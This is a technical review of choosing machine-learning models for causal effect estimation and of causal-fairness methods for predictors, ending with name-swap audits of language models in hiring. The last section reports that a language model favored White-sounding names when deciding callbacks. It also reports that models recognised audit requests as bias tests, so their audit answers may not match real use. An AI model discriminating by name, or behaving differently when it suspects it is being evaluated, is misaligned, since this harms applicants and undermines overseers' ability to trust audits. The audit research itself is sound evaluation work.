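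*High-dimensional regression adjustments in randomized experiments* (2016) proves that essentially any adjustment whose predictions converge to the truth gives an efficient estimate of the average effect. It extends the method to models selected by cross-validation, including random forests and neural networks. *Regression adjustment in completely randomized experiments with many covariates* (2023) develops a cross-fitted adjustment for trials with many covariates.

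Ordinary prediction error isn't always the best guide to precision, though. If only 2.6% of people get the treatment, an error of 1 in every treated prediction adds 37 to the term in brackets, while the same error in every untreated prediction adds 0.03. Ordinary prediction error gives more weight to the untreated arm, because most people are untreated. Choosing a model by it may make the interval wider than necessary, but won't bias the estimate. The plug-in estimator can be biased even in a trial, because regularization can shrink the treatment coefficient.

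### A Windows feature released in two ways

The best real-data evidence for selecting by prediction comes from *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (October 2026 version), by Justin Young and Eleanor Dillon of Microsoft. For two weeks in December 2022, Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random subset of devices. Other users could already turn it on themselves, and 4.5% of the 445,286 devices in a parallel sample had it on. So Young and Dillon could estimate the effect from the voluntary adopters and compare it with the experiment's result.

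The devices of people who opted in ran for 42% longer over the two weeks than the other devices, and 69% of them belonged to the most engaged group of users, compared with 45% of the others. The table gives the estimated effects on a general measure of device performance, with standard errors in parentheses. The trimmed sample leaves out the roughly one-third of devices whose estimated chance of having the feature on was below 2.6% or above 97.4%.

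| Sample and estimator | All devices | Trimmed |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary, raw difference | 1.208 (0.057) | 0.552 (0.061) |
| Voluntary, doubly robust | 0.247 (0.061) | 0.206 (0.056) |
| Experiment, raw difference | 0.433 (0.065) | 0.309 (0.082) |
| Experiment, doubly robust | 0.205 (0.059) | 0.210 (0.077) |

In the trimmed sample, the doubly robust estimate from voluntary adopters almost equals the experimental estimate. Trimming alone, without an outcome model, removed about two thirds of the error in the raw difference.

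Young and Dillon then recomputed the doubly robust estimate with nine kinds of nuisance model. Tuned boosted trees predicted best, with an $R^2$ of 0.13 for the outcome and an AUC of 0.60 for the treatment. Linear and logistic regression scored about 0.10 and 0.58. A random forest with default settings and a barely tuned neural network were near the bottom, and the network's AUC of 0.50 was no better than guessing. Models that predicted better generally gave effect estimates closer to the experiment's. The worst models gave estimates as biased as the raw difference, even though the estimator was doubly robust.

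This is strong evidence that careless fitting can make a good estimator perform badly, but weaker evidence about how to choose between good models. It covers one outcome in one dataset, and standard errors near 0.06 are too large to reliably rank models that differ by less than that.

The benchmark is also less reliable than a randomized result should be. Adjusting for covariates halved the experimental estimate in the full sample, from 0.433 to 0.205. Among the experimental devices, 49.5% of the treated and 44.9% of the untreated belonged to highly engaged users, a gap of almost ten standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Young and Dillon report that the sample passes a standard balance test, but that test measures the size of the differences, not whether chance could produce them. If the groups also differed in something nobody recorded, the benchmark would be inaccurate.

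### Flexible models in simulated data

Simulations avoid the problem of an uncertain benchmark. In *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017), Dorie, Hill and colleagues describe the 2016 competition whose data several later studies have reused. They took 58 covariates on 4,802 births from a real study, simulated treatments and outcomes in 77 different ways, and generated 100 datasets from each. Researchers submitted programs that had to estimate the average effect among the treated in all 7,700 datasets without human help. Other researchers analyzed 20 datasets by hand.

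The most consistent finding was that methods with a flexible outcome model did best. One of the four leading programs, calCause, used cross-validation to choose whichever of two models, a random forest or a Gaussian process (a method that fits smooth curves), better predicted outcomes without treatment. It then subtracted the chosen model's predictions from the treated people's recorded outcomes and averaged the differences. This plug-in estimate was among the most accurate entries.

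The results don't show that good effect estimates required the setting that predicts best. The two best entries among the analyses done by hand came from the same team and used the same doubly robust method with boosted trees. One chose the number of trees by cross-validation, while the other used 50,000, usually many more than cross-validation would choose. Both did well, but 20 datasets are too few to tell which was better.

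Accuracy also didn't guarantee good intervals. BART, which did badly in Hahn and colleagues' blood pressure example, was one of the four leading programs, but its 95% intervals covered the truth only about 82% of the time. After the competition, Dorie and colleagues added the targeted maximum likelihood correction to BART, which brought coverage close to 95% and made the intervals about 50% longer. They also tried running BART several times from different starting points, which *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) describes as common today.

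Weckstein and colleagues tested whether a much stronger predictor would do better still. They studied TabPFN and a similar pretrained network, Mitra, which both belong to a class called tabular foundation models. The first simulation is the four-variable one, adapted from Kang and Schafer, in which the analyst has either the original variables (the simple scenario) or nonlinear transformations of them (the complex one). The true effect is 6 for everyone. The table shows targeted maximum likelihood with cross-fitting, over 200 samples of 1,200 people:

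| Nuisance models | Bias, simple | Coverage, simple | Bias, complex | Coverage, complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.9% | 96% | 30.2% | 5% |
| Random forest | 8.6% | 84% | 18.9% | 47% |
| Ensemble with ordinary regression | 0.8% | 95% | 17.9% | 42% |
| Ensemble of flexible methods | 1.2% | 95% | 12.2% | 69% |
| TabPFN | 0.9% | 98% | 6.0% | 93% |
| Mitra | 1.1% | 96% | 3.2% | 94% |

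Only the foundation models did well in both scenarios. In the complex scenario, the conventional methods' coverage tended to get worse with more data because their bias shrank more slowly than their intervals. So the failure that Kang and Schafer made famous, in which both nuisance models are wrong, largely disappears when the analyst has a method that can learn the right functional forms.

The second simulation used the competition's covariates and 44 ways of generating treatments and outcomes, with 1,000 people in each dataset. With cross-fitting and targeted maximum likelihood, TabPFN had the lowest average error in all 35 settings where the average effect could be estimated. Its average bias was 0.8%, half that of the next best method.

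### What tuning adds

Bach, Schacht and colleagues (2024), in *Hyperparameter Tuning for Causal Inference with Double Machine Learning*, examined the link between prediction and effect estimates more directly. They used 1,600 datasets from a 2019 competition, which came from 16 processes. Each dataset had 200 covariates and 1,000 or 2,000 people. On each one, they tuned the lasso, random forests, boosted trees and an automatic system that searches over several methods.

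One study scored each pair of nuisance models for a doubly robust estimator by multiplying the root mean squared prediction errors of the outcome model and the propensity score model. Pairs with lower scores usually gave effect estimates with smaller errors. Selecting models by this score gave the lowest average error, but selecting by outcome prediction alone also did fairly well.

The most elaborate selection strategy did much better than a random forest with default settings because its candidates included other methods, not because of tuning. Its error was 2.9 times that of an idealized estimator that real analysts can't use, compared with 9.3 times for the default forest. Tuned random forests in the same kind of doubly robust model did no better, averaging about 9.6 times across the 16 processes, and a single process on which forests failed badly accounts for two thirds of that figure.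 The tuning was also narrow, since it varied only the depth of the trees between four and six levels.

Even the elaborate strategy's intervals covered the true effect only 81% of the time. Cross-fitting and a doubly robust formula also can't make up for nuisance models that are too crude. In another simulation, Bach and colleagues used trees with a single split for these models, and the effect estimate was severely biased despite both safeguards.

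Outcome prediction was a poor guide to whether to assume that the effect is the same for everyone. When the effect varied, choosing the model by how well it predicted outcomes gave the better choice in 76% of datasets. When the effect was constant, the model that assumed a constant effect predicted better in only 33% of datasets, although it estimated the effect more accurately in nearly 60%.

Tuning the model on half the sample and estimating the effect on the other half gave less accurate estimates than tuning on the full sample or within each cross-fitting fold, but the difference shrank as samples grew.

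### Large and small differences in prediction error

These results are compatible with Cao's simulation, where the best predictors gave a poor effect estimate because their errors were correlated. The size of the errors still limits how large the bias can be.

Suppose everyone's chance of treatment is near 50%, and one pair of models has a typical error of 0.5 in the outcome, the same in both arms, and 0.1 in the propensity score. The effect estimate is off by 0.2 if those errors are perfectly correlated, and by 0.1 if their correlation is 0.5. With a second pair whose errors are a quarter as large, the estimate can be off by at most 0.0125, so it is better unless the first pair's errors are almost uncorrelated. But if the second pair's errors are only 10% smaller, its estimate can be off by up to 0.162. If the first pair's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second pair then gives the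 worse estimate whenever the correlation between its own errors is above about 0.62.

Only a large difference in prediction error is therefore informative about bias in the effect estimate. The models in the Windows comparison ranged from well-tuned trees to a network that couldn't predict the treatment at all. Bach and colleagues found that prediction error and bias were clearly related across the whole range of models in one of their processes, but among the models that fitted very well, the remaining differences in bias were small and mostly random. Their combined score also includes the noise that no model can predict, which can hide differences between models when outcomes are noisy or samples are small.

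The type of confounding also matters. The 2016 competition's organizers varied how much the treatment and the outcome depended on the same terms, but left out targeted selection (treatment based on expected outcomes). BART did well on those data and much worse in the blood pressure example, which included targeted selection. An analyst can't use an average over thousands of simulated datasets to determine which of the two situations a real study resembles.

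### Four conditions for relying on prediction error

Prediction error is a usable guide when overlap is good, both nuisance models are well tuned, the estimator's bias is a product of the two models' errors, and the data contain the confounders. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

The favorable simulations mostly had overlap between the treated and untreated groups. In the four-variable design that Weckstein and colleagues used, 95% of people had a chance of treatment between about 4% and 77%. The 2016 competition guaranteed that every treated person had comparable untreated people. In the Windows data, all the methods overstated the effect somewhat before trimming, and only the doubly robust interval contained the experimental estimate.

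Young and Dillon applied the same tuning, averaging and trimming to a famous job training study, where trial participants differ greatly from the survey respondents used as the comparison group. With one survey, outcome modeling, weighting and the doubly robust estimator all gave an earnings gain of around $1,000, compared with $1,775 in the experiment, while matching gave a loss of about $1,300. With another survey, the estimates ranged from $1,100 to $2,400, compared with $1,761 in the experiment. The intervals for the three estimates near $1,000 were wide enough to include the experimental result, so these data show the uncertainty caused by poor overlap more clearly than they show bias.

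In the Windows data, the default random forest predicted both outcomes and treatment better than the barely tuned neural network. But some of its estimated propensities were extreme and produced enormous weights, so its doubly robust estimate was −55.4 when the true effect was about 0.2. Ranking the models by average prediction scores did not reveal this problem.

TabPFN failed in a similar way in small samples. With 200 people and no cross-fitting, its intervals covered the truth only 66% of the time in the simple scenario. It had memorized who was treated. Its propensity model had an AUC of at least 0.95 on the people it had learned from and about 0.71 on others, so prediction scores are a guide only if they come from people the model hasn't seen. Cross-fitting raised coverage by 27.5 percentage points in the simple scenario and 41.5 in the complex one. The problem returned in the second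 simulation, which had more covariates. Without cross-fitting, targeted maximum likelihood covered the average effect 58% of the time and the augmented estimator 85%.

**An estimator with product bias.** The evidence for plain outcome modeling is more limited and more mixed. In the trimmed Windows sample, the method's 95% interval contained the experimental estimate, as did those of the other estimators. In the full sample, its estimate was too high and its interval did not contain the experimental estimate. Young and Dillon varied the nine kinds of model only for the doubly robust estimator, so the close link between prediction and accuracy is not direct evidence about plain outcome modeling.

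In their supplement, Weckstein and colleagues report that the plug-in was usually less accurate than the doubly robust estimators in the four-variable simulation. In the 44-setting simulation it matched them, with an average bias of about 1% when TabPFN supplied the models and 2% with an ensemble that included ordinary regression. This result and calCause's success show that a sufficiently accurate outcome model needs no correction. But if the model is less accurate than hoped, nothing in the plug-in corrects the resulting error. Weckstein and colleagues also didn't compute intervals for the plug-in, so its coverage in those settings is unknown.

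**Measured confounders.** Most of these simulations guaranteed that the confounders were measured, but two of Bach and colleagues' 16 simulated processes did not. In those two, all four tuned methods had 3.6 to 7.2 times the error of the idealized estimator when used with the doubly robust model.

The Windows feature is a real example. Besides general performance, Young and Dillon studied the yes-or-no outcome that the feature was designed to change. It occurred on 98.6% of devices without the feature and 45.4% of those whose users had opted in, a relative fall of 54%. Their best methods also estimated a fall of 54%, but the fall measured in the experiment was 43%. Careful tuning had removed almost none of the bias, and they suspect that the data lack an important confounder.

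The outcome model for treated devices had an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, which was a possible sign of a missing confounder. But a low score doesn't prove that one is missing, because the outcome may just be noisy. The models for general performance explained only 13% of the variation and still gave a good estimate.

A standard sensitivity analysis was misleading. Young and Dillon calculated how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to reduce each estimated effect to zero. It would need to explain only 1.3% of the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome for general performance, but about 75% for the targeted outcome. The targeted-outcome estimate looked far more robust only because it was so far from zero, and it was the one that did not match the experimental result.

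## Training a fair predictor when the fairness measure depends on the same model

In fairness research, the outcome model is often the end product. A company may want a model that predicts, without discrimination, who will do well in a job. Nabi and Shpitser proposed estimating the discrimination and limiting it during training. The same model then makes the predictions and helps measure whether they are fair, and Nabi and Shpitser's warning about models chosen for prediction concerns this double role.

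### Direct and path-specific effects

Suppose a company hires men and women at the rates below, and a trade certificate is a legitimate reason to prefer an applicant.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a certificate | 60% | 30% |
| Hired, with a certificate | 50% | 40% |
| Hired, without one | 20% | 10% |
| Hired overall | 38% | 19% |

The certificate is a mediator, meaning that the trait influences it and it influences the outcome. Women's hiring rate is 19 points lower, partly because fewer women have the certificate and partly because the company hires women less often than men with the same qualification.

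Let $A$ be 1 for women and 0 for men, and let $M$ be the mediator. Write $Y(a,M(a'))$ for the outcome a person would have if their group were $a$ but their mediator had the value it would have had in group $a'$. The direct effect is the effect of the trait that does not pass through the mediator:

$$E[Y(1,M(0))] - E[Y(0,M(0))]$$

Nabi and Shpitser connect this definition to a 1996 ruling by a US appeals court. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex and everything else had been the same.

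The mediation formula turns the direct effect into something an analyst can compute:

$$\sum_{x,m}\big(E[Y\mid A=1,m,x]-E[Y\mid A=0,m,x]\big)\,p(m\mid A=0,x)\,p(x)$$

The direct effect is the average difference between women and men with the same mediator value and baseline variables $X$, weighted by the mediator's distribution among men. The example has no baseline variables, so the direct effect is 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.5) + 0.4 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.10. The other 9 points are the indirect effect through the certificate.

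The formula requires that no unmeasured variable confounds the relationships among the trait, the mediator and the outcome. It also requires that, among people with the same $X$, the mediator's value under one group is unrelated to the potential outcomes under the other. No experiment can test this second assumption directly, because nobody belongs to both groups at once.

With several mediators, some paths may be acceptable and others not. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, a construction agency considers applicants' strength test results. The test is relevant to the job, but rejecting women for having children is unfair. The unfair effect is a path-specific effect that covers the direct path and the path through the number of children. To compute it, the analyst treats the applicant as a woman along those two paths and as a man along the path through the strength test.

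Some path-specific effects can't be computed from the data even in principle, for example when an unmeasured variable affects both a mediator and the outcome. Nabi and Shpitser suggest measuring that variable, limiting a broader effect that includes the unfair one, or using bounds on the unfair effect. They object to deleting arrows from the causal diagram until the effect becomes computable, because the altered diagram no longer describes the real situation.

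### Maximizing the likelihood within a fairness bound

Nabi and Shpitser's method fits the model's parameters $\alpha$ by maximum likelihood, but allows only values that keep the estimated unfair effect $g$ within chosen limits:

$$\hat\alpha=\arg\max_\alpha\ \mathcal L(\text{data};\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \epsilon_l\le g\le\epsilon_u$$

They call the result a "fair world", meaning the closest distribution to the observed one that keeps the unfair effect small enough. For a linear outcome model without interactions, the direct effect is the coefficient of $A$, so setting it to zero is the same as dropping $A$ from the model.

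The method needs an estimator of the unfair effect, and they consider three for the direct effect. Let $f(a,m,x)$ be the outcome model, $q(m\mid a,x)$ the mediator model and $\pi(x)$ the propensity score, here the probability of being a woman. The plug-in estimator puts $f$ and $q$ into the mediation formula:

$$\frac1n\sum_i\sum_m\big[f(1,m,x_i)-f(0,m,x_i)\big]\,q(m\mid 0,x_i)$$

The weighting estimator uses recorded outcomes and no outcome model:

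$$\frac1n\sum_i\left[\frac{A_i}{\pi(x_i)}\,\frac{q(M_i\mid0,x_i)}{q(M_i\mid1,x_i)}\,Y_i-\frac{1-A_i}{1-\pi(x_i)}\,Y_i\right]$$

Weighting the women by the ratio of mediator probabilities makes certificates as common among them as among the men. In the example, a woman with a certificate gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and a woman without one gets 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The weighted hiring rate for women is then 28%, 10 percentage points below the men's 38%.

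The triply robust estimator extends the doubly robust idea to three models. With $\eta_a(x)=\sum_m f(a,m,x)\,q(m\mid0,x)$, it averages

$$\frac{A}{\pi}\,\frac{q(M\mid0,X)}{q(M\mid1,X)}\,[Y-f(1,M,X)]+\frac{1-A}{1-\pi}\,[f(1,M,X)-\eta_1]+\eta_1-\frac{1-A}{1-\pi}\,[Y-\eta_0]-\eta_0$$

(The published version adds the final $\eta_0$ instead of subtracting it, apparently a misprint.) The choice of estimator also determines which information the predictions can use:

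| Estimator | Models it uses | Consistent if | Predictions can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | Outcome, mediator | Both are correct | Group and baseline variables |
| Weighting | Propensity, mediator | Both are correct | Baseline variables |
| Triply robust | All three | Any two are correct | Baseline variables |

### The argument against using the outcome model

Nabi and Shpitser warn that the best predictor among the candidates may be misspecified, because the true relationship may be too complex for any of them. Most estimators that use a misspecified model are inconsistent, so keeping the estimated discrimination within limits doesn't ensure that the actual discrimination is gone.

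They recommend the weighting or triply robust estimator, with correct models for the trait and the mediator. The analyst can then tune the outcome model freely, because its errors don't affect the estimate.

The evidence on plug-in estimates supports the premises, although a flexible, well-tuned model may be close enough to the truth. The conclusion is ambiguous because "the discrimination" could mean the effect of gender on the recorded outcomes or its effect on the new model's predictions. An analyst has to estimate the effect on outcomes, whereas the predictions come from a function the analyst knows exactly.

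### The simulation

Nabi and Shpitser illustrate the argument with 4,000 simulated data points. The trait $A$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the baseline variables $X_1$ and $X_2$ are normal with mean 0, variance 2 and covariance 1. The mediator and outcome follow

$$\text{logit}\,P(M=1)=-3+0.8X_1+0.7X_2+0.3A+0.3AX_1+0.3AX_2$$

$$Y=5+3A+X_1+0.3X_2+0.8M+0.5A(X_1+X_2+M)+0.4X_1X_2+0.2M(X_1+X_2)+\text{noise}$$

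In these equations, changing $A$ from 0 to 1 with the other variables fixed adds $3+0.5(X_1+X_2+M)$ to the outcome. The baseline variables $X_1$ and $X_2$ average zero, and about 11.9% of people with $A=0$ have $M=1$, so the true direct effect is 3 + 0.5 × 0.119 ≈ 3.06. The paper describes its estimates as ratios, but the true ratio is about 1.55, so they must be differences.

The weighting estimator gave 3.01, and the triply robust estimator gave the same even with a wrong outcome model. The plug-in estimator gave 2.7 with a wrong outcome model that had terms for $A$, $X_1$, $X_2$, $M$ and $(AX_1)^2$.

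The wrong form explains little of the gap between 2.7 and 3.06, so most of it must have another source, such as sampling error. Because $A$ is randomized, least squares reproduces the mean outcome of each group, and the wrong model's estimate of the total effect, 3.20, is correct in large samples. Only the split between direct and indirect effects can be wrong. The true indirect effect is 0.14. With unlimited data, the wrong model would estimate an indirect effect of about 0.18 and a direct effect of about 3.01.

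Nabi and Shpitser then trained the wrong model while keeping its plug-in estimate between −0.5 and 0.5. When they put the trained coefficients into the triply robust formula, the estimate was 3.07. They concluded that the constraint had not removed the discrimination.

### What the 3.07 measures

The triply robust formula uses the recorded outcomes $Y$, which training a predictor can't change. It is consistent here because two of its three models, the propensity and mediator models, are correct. The propensity is 0.5 by design, and the constraint doesn't change the mediator model because the wrong outcome model has no interaction between $A$ and $M$. The formula therefore estimates the effect of $A$ on the recorded outcomes, about 3.06, whatever outcome model the analyst inserts, even one that gives everyone the same score.

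To measure the trained model's own direct effect, the analyst replaces the outcomes with the model's predictions. The mediation formula then contains no outcome model that could be wrong, because $f$ is the quantity of interest. For this model, the direct effect is the coefficient of $A$ plus the coefficient of $(AX_1)^2$ times the mean of $X_1^2$, and training kept that sum within 0.5 of zero.

The example shows that a constrained plug-in estimate can't reliably measure discrimination in the recorded outcomes, but it doesn't show that the trained predictor discriminates.

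In the outcome model that the recommended procedure selected, $A$ has a coefficient of 2.86 and the product $AM$ has a coefficient of 1.74. Under the true mediator distribution, the direct effect of $A$ is therefore 2.86 + 1.74 × 0.119 ≈ 3.07. The constraint did not reduce this effect because it acted on the models for the trait and the mediator. The final predictions have no direct effect only because they average over $A$ and $M$, which leaves them dependent on $X_1$ and $X_2$ alone. Averaging any outcome model this way would remove the direct effect from its predictions, with or without the constraint.

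Their warning still applies to anyone measuring discrimination in past decisions. A wrong mediator model can also hide a direct effect in a predictor. Suppose a predictor scores women 10 points below men among people with a certificate, and 10 points above men among people without one. If the mediator model's estimate is that 50% of men have the certificate, the direct effect appears to be zero. The true share is 60%, which makes the direct effect −2 points.

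### The cost of averaging

Nabi and Shpitser average over all possible values of the constrained variables, such as the mediator. A new applicant comes from the real world, so nobody knows what values those variables would have taken for that applicant in the fair world.

In the hiring example, an outcome model that uses only the certificate has no direct effect of gender. It predicts a 47% chance of being hired with the certificate and 14% without it. The plug-in version of the method averages these predictions over the certificate separately for men and women. Every man gets a score of 33% and every woman 24%, so a woman with a certificate scores below a man without one. The averaging turns an acceptable indirect effect into a direct use of gender. It also raises the squared error ten times as much as leaving gender out does.

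Besides records of criminal defendants, Nabi and Shpitser applied the method to the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 records and a yes-or-no outcome for whether income is above $50,000. They counted the direct effect of gender and its effect through marital status as unfair. In the unconstrained model, the unfair effect was an odds ratio of 3.16. Restricting it to between 0.95 and 1.05 reduced accuracy from 82% to 72%.

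The constrained predictions used only gender, age and nationality, because the method averaged over marital status, education, occupation, type of employer and working hours. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) describes 74% accuracy on the same data as that of a dummy classifier, which learns nothing from the variables. The ten-point loss therefore reflects the discarded information as well as the fairness constraint.

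### Turning the unfair effect into a coefficient

Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019), in *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models*, tried to make the training easier and the predictions better. They rewrite the outcome regression so that the unfair effect is a single coefficient. For the direct effect,

$$E[Y\mid A,M,X]=h(A,M,X)-\bar h(A)+w_0+w_AA$$

where $h$ contains everything that varies with the mediator and baseline variables, and $\bar h(A)$ is its average using the mediator's distribution in the group with $A=0$. The coefficient $w_A$ then equals the direct effect, so the analyst can set it to zero and use ordinary fitting software.

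They also propose a hybrid likelihood, which gives people in the data adjustable weights instead of equal ones. The method chooses the weights and the model together so that the weighted average of the unfair effect is zero. It trains on both past and new applicants, and its predictions use each person's actual mediator.

They tested the methods on 5,000 simulated people, a fifth of whom had no recorded outcome:

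| Method | Direct effect in the fitted model | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.19 | 0.999 |
| The 2018 method | 0.05 | 3.497 |
| Single coefficient | 0.00 | 3.377 |
| Hybrid likelihood | 0.02 | 1.166 |
| Both changes | 0.00 | 1.569 |

In a separate comparison using the 2018 method, prediction error also varied with the estimator. It was 3.459 with the plug-in, 5.009 with weighting and 4.867 with the triply robust estimator. Weighting and the triply robust estimator, the two recommended in 2018, gave the worst predictions because they average over the most information.

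### Correcting each person's variables

Chiappa and Gillam correct the person's variables instead of constraining the model's parameters. Suppose being a woman reduces applicants' work experience by two years on average, and the analyst considers this effect unfair. For a woman with five years, the method estimates how far she is above or below the model's prediction for a similar woman. It then adds that difference, which preserves her individual information, to the model's prediction for a similar man, giving a corrected value of seven years.

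For more complicated relationships, a neural network infers a hidden variable for each mediator. On the Adult data, accuracy was about 83% without the correction. With the correction, accuracy fell from 81.7% after 5,000 training steps to 80.2% after 8,000, 79.4% after 15,000 and 74.0% after 20,000.

The highest of these figures is misleading. Chiappa and Gillam point out that if the model misses part of how gender affects a mediator, the missing part ends up in the hidden variable and the correction doesn't remove it. After 5,000 steps, the hidden variable for marital status still differed greatly between men and women. Chiappa and Gillam then added a penalty on such differences, which had reduced them by about 99% after 8,000 steps. Misspecification is therefore a problem in the mediator model too, and accuracy alone doesn't reveal it.

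### Correcting by the predictor's own effect

*Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (Nabi and Benkeser, 2024) constrains the prediction function itself. It uses a general framework from *Statistical learning for constrained functional parameters in infinite-dimensional models* (Nabi, Hejazi and colleagues, 2024) to find the most accurate predictor whose average unfair effect is zero.

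For the direct effect, let $D$ be the weight from the weighting estimator, with a minus sign for people with $A=0$. The direct effect of a predictor $f$ is then $\Delta_f=E[D\,f]$. The smallest change in mean squared terms that removes it is proportional to $D$:

$$f^*=f-\Delta_f\,\frac{D}{E[D^2]},\qquad E[(f^*-f)^2]=\frac{\Delta_f^2}{E[D^2]}$$

If half the applicants in the hiring example are women, $D$ is 4 for women with a certificate, 1.14 for women without one and −2 for men:

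| Applicant | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Man with a certificate | 50% | 45.9% |
| Woman with a certificate | 40% | 48.2% |
| Man without one | 20% | 15.9% |
| Woman without one | 10% | 12.4% |

The average direct effect is now zero, but women with a certificate score about 2 points higher than comparable men, and women without one score 3.5 points lower. The correction raises the squared error by 0.0021. Scoring by the certificate alone would raise it by 0.0023 and give men and women with the same qualification the same score.

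The correction works only if the analyst estimates the right $\Delta_f$. If the outcome model is wrong, the predictor's effect differs from the effect in the recorded outcomes. Suppose the direct effect is 2.7 in the predictor and 3.06 in the recorded outcomes. Subtracting the recorded outcomes' effect would leave the predictor with an effect of 2.7 − 3.06 = −0.36.

Nabi and Benkeser tested this with a true unfair effect of 0.96 and an outcome model that omitted the product of two covariates. The plug-in estimator and a weighting estimator applied to predictions removed the unfair effect in large samples, but the weighting estimator applied to recorded outcomes clearly did not. The results for the triply robust estimator were less clear, but the remaining effect seemed to settle above zero. This reverses the 2018 advice for correcting a trained predictor, although the method still requires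 good models for the trait and the mediators. No version achieved the lowest possible prediction error, because the outcome model was wrong.

The formula for the increase in squared error also casts doubt on the best result from 2019. In that simulation $E[D^2]$ is about 5.17, so removing a direct effect of 2.19 from the predictions must raise the squared error by at least 2.19²/5.17 ≈ 0.93, to about 1.93. The hybrid method's error was only 1.166, so its predictions must still have had an average direct effect of at least 1.3 among the actual applicants. This is likely due to the adjustable weights. The direct effect in this simulation falls as $X$ rises, so giving more weight to people with high $X$ brings the weighted average to zero while barely changing the predictions. By the same error calculation, the method that combined both changes left an average direct effect of at least 0.5.

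### Who bears the correction

When overlap is poor, the correction adds little to the average squared error but changes the predictions for a few people a lot. In the earlier two-model example, half the people have a 50% chance of having $A=1$ and half have a 98% chance. To remove a total effect of 0.5 in that population, the best correction raises the predictions by 0.91 for the 1% of people who have $X=1$ but $A=0$. It changes everyone else's predictions by less than 0.04, and the average squared error rises by only 0.009. Model B's error was concentrated in the same 1%.

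Nabi and Benkeser call this a "blessing of positivity violations" but warn that the correction falls mostly on certain groups. They suggest checking which groups these are and considering constraints that apply to each kind of person.

Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint*, address the same weakness of average constraints. They want a classifier's decision for each person to stay the same when the person's group changes along the unfair paths. Nobody can estimate how often the decision would change, because the data never contain both versions of a person. If the acceptance rates in the two versions are $p_0$ and $p_1$, however, the probability of a change is at most

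$$2\,[p_1(1-p_0)+p_0(1-p_1)]$$

Their method penalizes this bound during training. It estimates both rates by weighting the classifier's own outputs, so a misspecified model of the recorded outcomes can't bias them. But the bound is crude, because a classifier that accepts 30% of people in both versions has a bound of 0.84 even if no decision changes. The bound gets close to zero only if the classifier accepts almost everyone or almost no one.

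### Accuracy against biased records

All these losses in accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves reflect discrimination. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) divides the loss among the causal paths that a method removes, and reports that fairness and accuracy are almost always in tension on real data. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) describes research that instead evaluated predictors against simulated fair outcomes, and found that accuracy and fairness improved together. The two findings are compatible because, if a company has underrated women, a predictor that corrects for this will match the company's records less often, even if it assesses applicants more accurately.

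Two methods from 2026 extend this work to numerical traits and outcomes. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) derives a formula for predicting a numerical outcome, such as a student's grade. The formula ranks the student against members of their own group with the same underlying merit, then predicts the average across groups of the grades at that rank. This removes the trait's entire effect, including any part that an employer or school might defend.

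*Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) studies traits such as age, for which comparing two groups is impractical. It measures how quickly the prediction changes with age along each causal path, using separate causal models for the predictor and for the process that generated the data. The prediction must not change with age along unfair paths, and it must change as the real outcome does along acceptable ones. The paper derives a condition under which both requirements can be met, and an algorithm that trades one off against the other when they cannot.

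An analyst can check the requirement for unfair paths using the predictor and a model of the mediators. The requirement for acceptable paths depends on how the predictor compares with the true relationship between the mediators and the outcome. A misspecified outcome model can therefore make a predictor appear to meet this requirement when it does not.

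## How far fairness audits can be trusted

A fairness audit checks whether decisions or predictions disadvantage a group. Some audits need no outcome model, so the choice of one can't distort them. For others an outcome model is hard to avoid. It depends on what the auditor has to estimate:

| Audit | What the auditor can observe | What the auditor has to estimate | Outcome model |
|---|---|---|---|
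| Randomized test with swapped names | Decisions on otherwise identical applications | A difference between two averages | Not needed |
| Predictor open to queries | The prediction for any set of inputs | How the other variables are distributed in each group | Not needed |
| Past decisions by people or a proprietary system | One decision per person | The decision for a similar person in the other group | Needed, unless the auditor can model group membership and the mediators well |
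| Outcomes recorded for only some people | For example, repayment of approved loans | The missing outcomes | Usually needed |

### Swapping names at random

In a 2004 experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The experimenters assigned the names, so nothing confounds the comparison, and the difference in callback rates estimates the effect of the name.

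Researchers now run the same test on language models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested whether 14 models would call back applicants for 6,006 real job postings. Each model received 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, called back only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black-sounding name in 443. The gap is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 2.4. Of the 13 later models, nine favored Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four showed no clear gap. The calculation uses no regression, so there is no outcome model to choose.

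In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. The gap for Black applicants in shortlisting and similar decisions was −0.2 points (−0.5 to 0.2). That figure is an average over the five models. One of them, Qwen3.5-397B, had favored Black-sounding names by 1.0 points in the other audit.

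The results of randomized audits still depend on how the audits are designed. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, which was about as large as any demographic difference they measured, or larger. When the four applications were identical apart from the names, the models ranked them as tied every time. When asked what such a request was for, the models answered that it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, so their answers in audits may not carry over to real use.

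Confounding can also return by accident. In a follow-up with reworded instructions, the subsample happened to pair Black-sounding names with weaker applications. Those names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the difference was 0.01 points among applications shared across the name groups.

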